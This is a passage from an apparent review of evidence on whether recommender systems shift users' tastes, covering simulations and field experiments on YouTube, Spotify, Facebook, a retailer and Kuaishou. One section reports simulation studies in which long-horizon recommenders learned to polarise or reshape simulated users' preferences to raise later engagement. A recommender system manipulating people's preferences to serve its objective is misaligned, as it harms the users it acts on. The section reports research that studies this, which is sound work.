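These experiments can still rule out some drift rules. In the rule that Bi and colleagues used for tastes, with γ = 0.8, every video moves a viewer a fifth of the way towards its own position. If opinions followed that rule, with conservative videos at 1 and liberal ones at 0, a 12-point difference over four choices would leave the two groups 0.12 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 0.07, apart. For conservatives in the gun-control study, the confidence interval went no higher than 0.04. With γ = 0.99 the predicted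 gap is only 0.005, far too small for any of these experiments to detect. So if opinions followed this kind of rule at all, they would have to move much more slowly than the simulated tastes did. Opinions about gun laws are probably harder to change than a liking for football videos, so the result doesn't carry over directly to tastes.

In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose what to watch. They saw a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on participants' opinions, but whether the sequence was liberal or conservative had a modest effect on moderates. In the earlier studies, moderates had also shifted slightly toward the side of their first video when slanted recommendations followed it. The surveys could therefore detect persuasion when participants'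 viewing differed enough.

Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, which is long for a persuasion experiment (the median exposure was 101 seconds in a set of comparable studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed) but very short compared with habitual viewing. The recommendations also weren't based on participants' viewing histories. Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

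### Two weeks of extra news on YouTube itself

Yu and colleagues ran a longer experiment on YouTube itself, between November 2022 and January 2023. They recruited 2,142 frequent users, of whom 1,188 stayed active enough to analyze, and had them install a browser extension for four weeks. In the second and third weeks, the extension influenced the recommender for a random group by playing a news video every ten minutes in a background tab the user didn't see. The videos came from reliable outlets, half from the center, a quarter from the left and a quarter from the right. Another group saw banners on YouTube about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change.

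The hidden videos changed what the recommender suggested and, through it, what people watched. News rose from 8% to 16% of recommendations and from 4.5% to 19% of viewing. People with the hidden videos watched about one more news video per active day than the control group, and their political viewing became less one-sided. The banners had no significant effect. Over the whole period, a rise in news recommendations predicted more news viewing the next day much more strongly than news viewing predicted later recommendations.

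The survey at the end of the third week found no effect of the extra news on affective polarization, belief in false claims, political participation or support for democratic norms. This null result is weaker evidence than those from the Facebook experiments. The main analysis compared the answers of people who had watched more news with those of people who had watched less, rather than comparing the randomly assigned groups, and people who choose to watch more news differ from others in many ways. Two weeks may also have been too short for an effect to appear.

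The fourth week, after the extension had stopped playing news, comes closer to measuring taste. News still made up 8.7% of what the treated group watched, nearly double its share in the first week. This increase doesn't show that they had come to like news more, because YouTube was still basing its recommendations partly on the hidden videos, and 19% of those recommendations were news. Relative to what YouTube recommended, they watched slightly less news than before, at 0.46 percentage points for every point of news in their recommendations, down from 0.57 in the first week.

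That doesn't prove their interest in news had fallen, since the fourth week fell at Christmas or New Year for most of them, when there is less news and people want less of it. But it gives no sign that they had developed a taste for news either. The change that clearly lasted was in YouTube's estimate of their interests. Offering both groups the same list at the end could have shown whether the interests themselves had changed too.

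Bot studies, however large, cannot show whether recommendations change viewers' interests, because a bot's "interest" is an instruction in its program and stays the same no matter how many videos it watches. They measure only how the recommender responds to a user. Their results can help researchers build the recommender in a simulation by showing how quickly it should pick up a new interest and drop an old one. The rule for how simulated users' preferences drift has to be based on data from people.

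## What do commercial experiments show about lasting changes in taste?

Shops and streaming services record what millions of customers buy and play, and can change the recommendations for a random share of them. Most drift simulations also model something closer to these purchases and plays than to feelings about political parties.

### A prediction about sales

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) argued that recommenders could both help customers discover obscure products and make the bestsellers sell even more. This could happen if a recommender led each person to unfamiliar products but led everyone to the same ones. At the time, people disagreed about which of the two effects recommenders would have. A large randomized experiment later tested the prediction.

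They began with a model of a shop that sells two products, white and black. Without a recommender, each customer buys white with probability p. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and customers accept the suggestion with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead, and p(1 − r) if it is behind.

With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, these chances are 85% and 35%. White's market share eventually settles at one of these values, depending on luck in the early sales. It settles at 85% about 73% of the time. Otherwise black ends up with 65% of the market, even though customers left to themselves would buy white 70% of the time. Tastes never change in this model because p is fixed. Market share can therefore be a very poor guide to what people like.

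Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products as points on a map. Customers prefer products near them but know only part of the catalogue, mostly the mainstream products in the middle of the map. A recommendation makes a product permanently familiar to the customer and briefly more attractive. One recommender suggests the products that have sold best among similar customers, and the other does the same but ranks products lower if they are popular with everybody. The table also gives the Gini coefficient of sales, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales.

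| Recommender | Different products bought per customer | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| Popular with similar customers | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| Same, with popular products marked down | 1.83 | 0.74 |

Only the recommender that gave less weight to popular products broadened individual choices while concentrating overall sales. Its effect on concentration was small, and in 17% of the runs sales became less concentrated. The simulation therefore supports the claim that the two effects can occur together, but not that they usually do.

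A further test used a simple drift rule, in which buying a product made the customer more likely to buy it again. This weakened the recommender's influence rather than strengthening it. With a strong habit effect, the recommender that favoured popular products raised the Gini coefficient by 0.02 instead of 0.09, because customers stuck to what they had been buying before the recommender was introduced.

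### The test in a real shop

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. About 876,000 visitors saw no recommendations, 137,000 saw products that people had bought along with the one on the page, and 125,000 saw products that people had viewed along with it.

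As predicted, both kinds of recommendation concentrated overall sales on fewer types of product. Recommendations based on purchases significantly raised the Gini coefficient in 7 of the shop's 16 departments, and those based on views did so in 4. Neither significantly lowered it in any department. Less popular products also sold more with recommendations than without, but popular ones gained more.

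The Gini coefficient rose by an average of about 0.07 across the 16 departments when recommendations were based on purchases. This is between the simulation's values of 0.02 and 0.09, but the agreement means little because the coefficient depends on how finely a shop groups its products and how many of each it sells.

The evidence that individuals bought a wider range is much weaker. Lee and Hosanagar found no consistent change in individual diversity. Only 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most of those bought a single item, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a change. Films were an exception, though only 993 people bought them. Individual film purchases became more varied, while overall film sales became more concentrated. The top genre's market share was 11 percentage points higher among people who saw recommendations based on purchases, where it was comedy, than in the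 control group, where it was action.

The whole catalogue also provided some indirect evidence. The researchers linked two types of product whenever the same customer had bought both. With recommendations based on purchases, the average number of links for the top five types rose from 36 to 52. Customers seem to have combined more kinds of product, but many of them explored the same ones.

So a simulation in which the simulated customers' tastes never changed correctly predicted the direction of a recommender's effect on a real shop's sales. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the real shoppers' tastes changed. It also can't show whether the new buying pattern lasted, because Lee and Hosanagar had no purchase data from after the two weeks.

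### What simulations on Amazon data add

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started a simulation from real Amazon purchases. They reported that, as predicted, individual purchases in the simulation became more varied, especially among medium and heavy buyers, while total sales became more concentrated.

Four months later, the same team revised the first half of that conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, having found that individual histories became less varied over time. The decline followed a similar path at every level of reliance on recommendations, from none to complete, so the recommender is probably not its main cause.

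The measure of individual diversity may also exaggerate the narrowing, because routine repeat purchases can look like a loss of variety. It is a Gini coefficient for how evenly a person's purchases are spread over the products they have bought. Someone who has bought five products once each scores 0. If she then buys coffee, one of the five, five more times, her score rises to 0.4, although she hasn't given up anything she used to like.

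The concentration of total sales depended strongly on the recommender. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 if shoppers ignored recommendations and 0.95 if they always followed them. With ItemKNN, the recommender of the eight most similar to the Canadian retailer's system, the change was modest. On music data, even SpectralCF had little effect on concentration. The simulations support the prediction for most of the recommenders on shopping data, but they give no single figure that a company could use as a forecast. Like other simulations that only start from real data, they add no new evidence about how real shoppers react.

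### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home page offered each of them ten podcasts. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based mainly on the music each user had played. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country.

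Personalization raised the number of podcasts played per person by 29%, from about 8 podcasts per 100 people. The increase came from more people trying podcasts. The number who played at least one rose by 36%, while people who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

Individual listening appeared to become less diverse. The researchers measured diversity as entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower in the treatment group. This comparison may be biased, because personalization attracted extra listeners, who may have differed from the rest. Among everyone in the experiment, entropy was 21% higher in the treatment group, because people who played nothing scored zero and the treatment group had fewer of them.

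Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either set of recommendations, and found that their entropy also fell, by 0.07. The estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and the extra listeners. Part of the fall could also have come from people choosing shows with fewer category labels, since someone who plays a single show has an entropy of 0 if the show has one label and 0.69 if it has two.

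Personalization also made listeners less alike, with a 6% rise in a measure of how far each listener's mix of categories differed from the average. Listening also spread over more shows, and the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

The Spotify result seems to contradict the retail experiment, where recommendations concentrated sales. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in the algorithms, the settings and the measures of diversity all contributed to the difference in results. The measures can't be the whole explanation, because the Gini coefficient rose at the retailer and fell at Spotify.

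A simpler explanation is that the experiments had different control groups. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Spotify compared personalized recommendations with a list of popular shows. Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a bestseller list, which produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, higher than either of their recommenders did. Their model therefore implies that adding a recommender to a shop without one concentrates sales, but replacing a bestseller list with a recommender spreads them out, and both experiments fit that pattern.

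### Did Spotify's listeners acquire new tastes?

Holtz and colleagues also found changes outside the home page, in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered, such as search and users' own libraries. People in the treatment group played 10% more podcasts in those parts, and among people who played any there, diversity was 3% lower. The researchers suggest that personalized recommendations may affect preferences. They cite an experiment on a news site by Claussen and colleagues (2019), in which personalization also narrowed what people read in sections that were not personalized.

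Spotify's result could have a simpler explanation than a broad change in taste. The app hid the shelf of suggestions as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so people who found a show there had to get to the next episode another way, often through search or their library. Some of the listening outside the home page may therefore have been people continuing with a show that the shelf had recommended. That would be a real effect of the recommendation, but it would only require people to like that show.

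### Giving both groups the same system

People's behavior after an experiment ends is better evidence of a lasting change than their behavior during it. A platform can first give two random groups the same system to check that they behave alike, then treat them differently for a while, and finally give both the same system again. If the groups now see the same things, any remaining difference in their behavior must come from a change that the treatment caused in the people.

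Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) used this design at Google in *Focusing on the Long-term* to test whether people who see poor search ads learn to ignore ads in general. Suppose a control group clicks on 3.0% of the ads it sees, and a group that sees poorer ads clicks on 2.4%. Some of the gap arises because people have less reason to click on poorer ads. If both groups then see the same ads and click on 3.0% and 2.8% of them, the remaining gap of 0.2 percentage points measures how much the second group has learned to ignore ads.

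A platform can also measure learning while the treatment continues. Google compared people who saw the changed advertisements every day with people assigned to see them for only one day. Both groups saw the same kind of advertisements on the day of the comparison, but only the first group had seen them on earlier days. Repeating the comparison each day showed how fast the learning built up.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that people became less likely to click after seeing poor advertisements and more likely after seeing good ones. Google used the results to give quality more weight in its advertising auction and to halve the number of advertisements in mobile search.

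This is strong evidence that a platform can change how people respond to the same material, and can measure the change. It is less clear whether the change counts as preference drift. Someone who stops looking at advertisements has probably learned that they are rarely useful. She may still want new shoes as much as before. A drift rule that recorded her lack of clicks as a dislike of shoes would be wrong. A simulation would also be wrong if poor recommendations never made its users less willing to click.

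The design is harder to apply to a personalized feed. Search ads depend heavily on what a person has just typed, so two people who type the same words can see similar ads. A feed depends on each person's history, which the treatment has changed. As with the Facebook and YouTube experiments, researchers would therefore need to show both groups some of the same items to isolate a change in taste.

### What remained after the Spotify experiment

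Spotify's follow-up came fairly close to this design. After the experiment ended, Holtz and colleagues compared the two groups every half month from early May to mid-July 2019. The differences in how much people listened, how varied their listening was and how much listeners differed from one another all shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This happened both on the home page and elsewhere in the app. The researchers conclude that a short period of personalized recommendations did not change what people listened to in the long term.

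This is evidence against a runaway drift rule, at least for podcasts. Under such a rule, the differences between the groups should have kept growing after the experiment, but they shrank. This could have happened because tastes quickly returned to baseline, or because tastes never changed and people were trying what the app showed them.

However, the treatment was weak, because the ten suggestions did not change for two weeks and most people never played any of them. Spotify then made podcasts less prominent for everyone, which gave people fewer chances to act on any new taste. In late May it also launched the personalized shelf for all users. After that, the gap could have closed because the control group caught up rather than because the treatment group went back to its old habits.

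The follow-up could also have missed a small lasting effect. The original 29% increase had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and an experiment that precise can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. If listening varied about as much during the follow-up, it could have missed a lasting effect nearly a fifth as large as the original. The change may have been much larger than average among the few people who became regular listeners.

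### Do recommenders that plan ahead change people more?

Spotify's recommender predicted which podcasts a person would follow, rather than planning a sequence of suggestions to make that person a better customer months later. In simulations, recommenders with longer planning horizons seem to shift users more.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found a version of this effect without training a recommender to plan ahead. The recommenders learned to predict a user's next choice. In some runs, an outer program periodically compared several recommenders and replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The mix of users and their interests shifted more in those runs. A recommender that happened to make its users easier to predict would perform better later, so the outer program was more likely to copy it. A company that repeatedly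 keeps whichever recommender does best in long tests could create a similar pressure, even if each recommender optimises only the next click.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender of political posts to maximise simulated users' long-term engagement. It learned to polarise users with early recommendations so that they would click more reliably on later ones. Carroll's long-horizon recommender also shifted users' preferences more than the myopic one did, and it got 32% more engagement than the myopic one.

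In all these simulations, the researchers wrote rules under which a recommender could benefit later from changing users' tastes. The results therefore don't show how often a real platform could do this, or how much it would gain.

The direction of the shift also depends on what keeps people coming back. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020), which found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave. If variety makes them stay, a recommender that optimises for retention should broaden their tastes. But the study can't establish that variety makes people stay, because people who love music may both listen more widely and stay longer.

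### Long-horizon recommenders on live platforms

YouTube has tested reinforcement-learning recommenders on real users. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes one that chose from millions of videos. The paper's main improvement to this recommender raised viewing time by less than 1%. Both versions in that test used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what difference the longer horizon made.

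Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) made a more useful comparison in *SlateQ*. They took a YouTube recommender that optimised immediate engagement and added an estimate of the later engagement each recommendation would lead to. In a live experiment, this raised engagement by about 1%.

Kuaishou trained a recommender to bring people back to its app by rewarding it for shortening the time between a person's visits (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). In live tests, more users returned, and Kuaishou adopted the system for the whole app.

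None of these three papers measured preferences. They report viewing time, engagement and return visits, all of which can rise for several reasons. Someone may return to Kuaishou sooner because she has come to like a kind of video that the app has a lot of, which is the drift in Carroll's simulation. She may also return sooner without that drift, because the videos suit her existing tastes better or because opening the app has become a habit.

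YouTube's gain of about 1% is much smaller than the 32% in that simulation. Real users may offer far fewer opportunities to raise engagement by changing their tastes than simulated users, who were designed to offer them. YouTube's existing recommender may also have been very good, or the new one may have looked only a short way ahead. A small gain in engagement doesn't prove that tastes changed little, since a recommender could move people from one interest to another that they find only slightly more engaging.

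A platform could test for lasting changes in taste by extending an experiment it was already running, in which one group gets a long-horizon recommender and the other a myopic one. After several months, it could switch both groups to the myopic recommender and mix the same randomly chosen videos into their feeds. If the groups responded differently to those videos, the long-horizon recommender had probably changed what people like, or at least what they expect to like. Kuaishou already has most of what it needs for this test, since it inserted random videos into people's feeds to create the KuaiRand dataset.

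## Where do simulated users drift too much, and where too little?

Bots that click on whatever YouTube recommends reach more extreme videos than most real viewers do. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked how a recommender could favor extreme videos without being the main reason people watch them. In their small simulation, whether the recommender seems to push people towards the extremes depends on a single assumption about how users choose from the recommendations.

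### The amplification paradox

The simulation has 600 users, ordered from the most left-wing to the most right-wing, and 600 videos in five topics: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 center, 125 right and 75 far right. A table gives the utility of each video to each user. Each user values all the videos in a topic equally, and fewer users value the more extreme topics.

The recommender has no access to this table. It is a collaborative filter, which recommends what similar users have watched. For each user, it finds the ten others with the most similar viewing records and scores every video by how many of those ten have watched it, giving more weight to the closest matches. The user picks one video from a list of 20 and then gets a new list. To create initial viewing records, the researchers first let every user choose for about 60 rounds, with each video's chance of being picked proportional to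 its value. They then repeatedly took a random user, replaced that user's record with a single video, and tried two ways of choosing.

In the first test, simulated users picked at random from the recommended videos, much as an audit bot does. Wherever they started, they got more and more far-left and far-right recommendations. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step, close to the 12.5% share in the catalogue, to about 17% at the twentieth.

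In the second test, users started with a video from their favorite topic and chose according to their preferences. The researchers compared what they watched with a baseline, which is the share of each topic they would watch if they chose from the whole catalogue in the same way:

baseline for a topic = total value of the topic's videos / total value of all videos

A right-leaning man might value each far-right or right-wing video at 4, each center video at 1 and everything else at 0. The far-right videos are worth 75 × 4 = 300 to him and the whole catalogue is worth 1,000, so his far-right baseline is 30%. If 20% of what he watches is far right, the recommender has reduced his far-right viewing, even though 20% is well above the far-right share of the catalogue.

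Simulated users who followed their preferences never watched extreme videos more often than their baseline, whichever topic they started from. The same recommender seemed to amplify extreme videos when users clicked blindly and to do the opposite when they followed their preferences. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this happens because few people want the videos, not because the videos are extreme, so the same could happen with another niche topic, such as Japanese carpentry.

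The simulation can explain what people watch, but it can't test preference drift because its table of values never changes. Its baseline could even hide drift on a real platform. Suppose years of recommendations raised the value the man places on far-right videos from 2 to 4. His baseline would have risen from 18% to 30%. If far-right videos are 25% of his viewing, the recommender is amplifying them relative to the old baseline but suppressing them relative to the new one.

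The researchers call their model an "existence proof" and tried only one set of parameters. Other ranking systems can have the opposite effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a personalized ranking that rewarded engagement increased consumption of ideologically extreme material. Realistic user choice therefore doesn't guarantee a moderate result.

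### Users who accept everything and cannot leave

In many simulations, each accepted recommendation shifts the user's tastes and also becomes training data for the recommender. A simulated user who accepts too many recommendations will therefore drift too far. Real people are much choosier, like the online shoppers who usually clicked on none of their recommendations.

Real users also look for what they want when the feed stops supplying it. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, ran an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, two million users got randomly chosen posts instead of personalized ones, while six million kept the usual algorithm. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts, mostly about Muslims. But they shared only 20% fewer, because they became 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. A survey found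 no difference in political attitudes and ruled out a change of 5 percentage points.

Kalra then fitted a model of user behavior and estimated that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. The reduction would be 1% if users shared a fixed proportion of what they saw, as some simulated users do. But the estimate shouldn't be used directly in a drift simulation, because Kalra's model assumes that tastes are fixed. The raw falls of 27% and 20% are also much closer together than the estimate would imply, partly because people used the app less.

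Simulated users could drift too little if things people didn't choose also change their tastes, as the mere-exposure rule assumes. A video feed, for example, may play several seconds of a clip before the viewer can skip it. A simulation that updates tastes only after clicks would miss any effect of those seconds.

Most simulated users also have no way to leave. On the Indian platform, time spent fell by 35% with the random feed. The people who had seen the most toxic posts reduced their viewing most, and they reported spending more time on other apps. Leaving limits drift because the recommender can't influence people who have left. It would especially hurt the long-horizon strategy of showing people several weeks of dull videos to give them a more profitable taste. If 5% of the remaining users left each week, about 40% would be gone after ten weeks.

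Simulations can include departures. In *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024), users leave if the recommendations are too far from their interests, and creators leave if too few people watch them. Departures can make drift look larger than it is. If a site shows more football and the people who dislike football leave, the average remaining user will like football more, even though nobody's taste has changed. Someone who moves to a similar app may keep drifting there, where the first platform can't measure it.

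### Boredom and life outside the app

A simulated user who never gets bored can watch chess videos forever and like each one a little more than the last. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, tested how long this growth lasts for real listeners. They used data from a music streaming service on 125,000 people who had each been offered at least one of 124 newly released songs 40 times within two months. If someone played at least 30 seconds of a song, they counted it as a sign of interest. The curve they fitted to the data was

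interest = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²

where x is the number of times the person has come across the song. Interest stops rising when 0.0048 equals 0.0004x, which happens at x = 12. The changes are small. According to the fitted curve, the chance of listening rises from about 79% to nearly 80%, then falls to about 75% by the fortieth time. These listeners were probably fans, since few other people would come across the same song 40 times in two months.

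People tire of topics as well as songs. In *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied what tens of millions of people watched on Kuaishou. After someone had watched many videos in one category, they became less likely to watch another from it than one from a different category. A mere-exposure rule without boredom may therefore fit the first few videos well but become less accurate with each later one.

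But boredom often passes. Someone who is sick of a song in December may love it again in June, so a modeller who treats boredom as a permanent loss of taste replaces one kind of false drift with another. Some people may also respond to repetition by wanting more. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports addiction-like viewing in two short-video datasets, with differences between users. A simulation with neither boredom nor habit could understate how strongly the most affected users return to the same material. The evidence comes from logs, so some of the apparent craving may be due to the recommender getting better at choosing videos.

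Many simulations also leave out everything people see outside the platform. Under the mere-exposure rule, a person's taste settles at the average of what they see. If a feed supplies a quarter of what someone sees about politics, moving the feed one unit to the right eventually moves their opinion a quarter of a unit. A simulation in which they see nothing but the feed moves their opinion the whole unit.

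In a statement on the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics website, two leaders of the 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies list this among the possible reasons changing the feeds did not change political attitudes. But outside sources don't always dilute the effect of a feed. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, found that people who watched extremist YouTube channels often reached them through links on other sites. If a person's websites, friends and feed all lean the same way, a simulation that leaves out the websites and friends would understate the drift. It would also miss a feed's indirect effects, such as introducing someone to a partisan website that they then visit every day.

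### One drift constant and a susceptible minority

The drift constant that Bi and colleagues chose would make opinions about gun control change much too fast, judging by the experiments with slanted video recommendations. A constant that fast could be right for a new song, where familiarity seems to matter only for the first dozen plays.

Giving everyone the same constant causes a further error, even if it is the correct average. Suppose half of the users keep 80% of their old taste after each click on football and the other half keep 99%. The table compares these users with a simulation that gives everyone the average, 89.5%.

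| Clicks on football | Fast half | Slow half | True average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 5% | 36% | 43% |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 70% | 99.6% |

The figures are the share of users' old taste that has gone. The simulated average is too high because the fast half soon has almost no old taste left to lose, while the slow half keeps most of it for a long time. After five clicks, the simulated change in the fast half is 43%, when it should be 67%. Using a single constant for all users can therefore overstate average drift while understating it for the users who change most.

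The small share of users who change a lot may matter most. If recommendations moved 1% of users by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, too small for the 2020 Facebook experiments to detect. On a platform with 100 million users, that 1% would be a million people.

Researchers may already have large enough samples to find any susceptible people. The experiment on like-minded sources had about 11,700 people in each group, so 1% would be 117 per group. By the usual formula, that is enough to detect an effect of about 0.37 standard deviations, much less than a full one. The hard part is knowing in advance which 117 people to look at. The subgroups the researchers tried showed no effect, but susceptible people may have shared some other trait, or there may have been no such people.

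Chen and colleagues combined surveys with browsing records for 1,181 Americans in 2020. They found that most views of extremist and similar "alternative" channels came from a small group who already had high levels of gender and racial resentment. Many of them subscribed to the channels, which led YouTube to recommend more of their videos.

This is good evidence that an average can hide a minority with very unusual viewing, but much weaker evidence that the minority is easily influenced. People who already held strong resentments and subscribed to matching channels may have changed less than anyone. If a modeller assumed that the heaviest viewers were also the easiest to influence, the simulation could exaggerate drift in the group it was meant to describe better.

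### Friends and followed accounts

Most simulated users interact only with the recommender. Real users also influence one another, so a change in one person can spread. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Facebook experiment in which a message let users share that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. A simulation without friends would miss those 280,000 votes, 82% of the total, even if it predicted the direct effect perfectly.

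Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, works out how much of such an effect an A/B test would miss. In a simple case, a new feature makes each user write Δ extra posts a week. Users also write more when their friends do: if all of a user's friends write one extra post, the user writes ρ extra posts, where ρ is less than 1. If the platform gives everyone the feature, each user's total increase x includes the response to friends, so

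x = Δ + ρx, which gives x = Δ/(1 − ρ).

In an A/B test, treated and untreated users have about the same mix of treated and untreated friends. Friends' influence therefore raises posting equally in both groups and cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the direct effect, Δ. The test detects a fraction 1 − ρ of the full effect, or a quarter when ρ is 0.75.

Trencséni gets a similar formula when each additional post from friends has less influence than the one before. The calculations use artificial networks of up to a billion users, so they show how large the error could be but don't measure it on Facebook. They also concern how much people post, but the same reasoning would apply to tastes if people passed on those they had picked up from their feeds.

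*Toxic content and user engagement on social media* found part of such a chain in an experiment with a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The posts its users wrote became less toxic, and their friends would have seen those posts whether or not they had the extension. The accounts a user follows can also prolong an effect, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest happened on X.

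Friends can also keep someone's tastes from changing. A woman whose feed fills up with football may still discuss recipes with the same five friends, and a simulation without them would overstate how much her tastes drift. But Kalra reports that users of the Indian platform rarely follow one another, so a simulation of that platform would lose little accuracy by leaving out the social network within it.

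### Creators who change what they make

In a simulation with a fixed supply of posts, a ranking that favors anger can only promote the angriest posts that already exist. On a real platform, it also gives people a reason to write angrier ones. Facebook's ranking seems to have had this effect after the company changed it in 2018 to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Facebook scored these interactions by giving a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30.

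Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Facebook's researchers found publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational and outraged in response to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. The party had a motive to blame Facebook for its negative campaigning, but people in several countries complained about the same incentive.

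Randomized evidence confirms that creators respond to attention, at least in how much they post. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a Twitter experiment with 4.9 million users. For two weeks, Twitter showed some users' posts more often, which brought them more likes, replies and shares. Each extra response led the average user to spend only 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks. For the most responsive 1%, the increase was more than two minutes, about 19 times the median. The extra attention also led users to post more. Srinivasan (2023) found a larger response to a larger reward on Reddit and TikTok, where people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month.

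None of this shows how far creators' responses change their audience's tastes. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) study this theoretically in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*. In their model, recommendations change users' preferences, and creators change their content to attract more users. They prove that such a system always polarizes. Common methods for diversifying recommendations don't prevent this, but limiting each user to the most relevant items can. The proof depends on the model's rules for how people change, which still need testing on real users and creators.

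Stray and colleagues expect creators to adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive posts, and that adaptation could also work against drift. Creators can also leave. The paper that models departures cites a study of the streaming site Twitch, which found that when a star left, smaller creators of similar content made less effort and people watched less of that kind of content. A simulation with a permanent supply of such streams would overstate how long viewers could keep developing a taste for them.

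### New items and longer periods

A fixed catalogue can hide drift because it has no new items for users to develop a taste for. In listening data collected by Sguerra and colleagues, interest in new songs rose before it fell, but interest in songs from 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, only fell. A modeller who calibrated a simulation with the old songs would see only falling interest and might conclude that repeated listening never makes anyone like a song more.

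But a fixed catalogue can also exaggerate drift. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a steady supply of new items could stop users' interests from becoming extreme. Whether a fixed catalogue overstates or understates drift therefore depends on whether new items would move users further in the same direction or lead them to other interests.

A short simulation will miss slow drift. The 20 steps in the amplification paradox model could represent a single evening on YouTube. Experiments can also be too short to detect slow drift, and many, including the tests that switched off feed algorithms, can miss a lasting effect that built up before they began.

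Extrapolating from a short experiment is also hard. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the example of teenagers who quit social media for three weeks. Over three years, the benefits to their mental health might grow as old habits fade, or shrink as the novelty wears off. Drift may also grow or fade over time. If an early change in taste fades, as the changes in podcast listening on Spotify did, multiplying a two-week effect by 26 would greatly exaggerate the effect after a year.

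Even a lasting change in behavior may not be preference drift. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a week-long campaign on a short-video platform, in which celebrities appeared between 1 and 5 a.m. to tell viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, overall use rose by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers think some viewers already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had shown them too few to detect this until the campaign supplied the missing data. It then showed them more. If the researchers are right, viewing changed for weeks because the recommender had better data about tastes people already had.

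### Blind spots that field experiments share

People in field experiments can ignore posts, get bored, leave and watch television, so these experiments avoid most of the simplifications that make simulated users drift too much. But the experiments often share the simplifications that hide drift.

Most experiments change the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends keep their usual feeds. Felton calls this a local intervention and contrasts it with a global one, such as nearly all teenagers joining social media. Creators also have little reason to adapt to a small experiment, so the new posts participants see each day were still written for the old ranking. Kalra notes that creators' incentives stayed the same because only 1% of the platform's users got the random feed. A test on some people also may not predict the effect on everybody because, as Mummalaneni and colleagues point out,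 boosting all Twitter posts equally would not have changed their order.

If a simulation and an experiment both leave out the effects of friends and creators and both show little drift, their agreement is weak evidence that a platform-wide change would have little effect. If the simulation predicts much more drift than the experiment measures, those missing effects are unlikely to explain the gap, since neither includes them. The gap more likely comes from assumptions that only the simulation makes, such as users who accept every recommendation or a drift rate that is too high.

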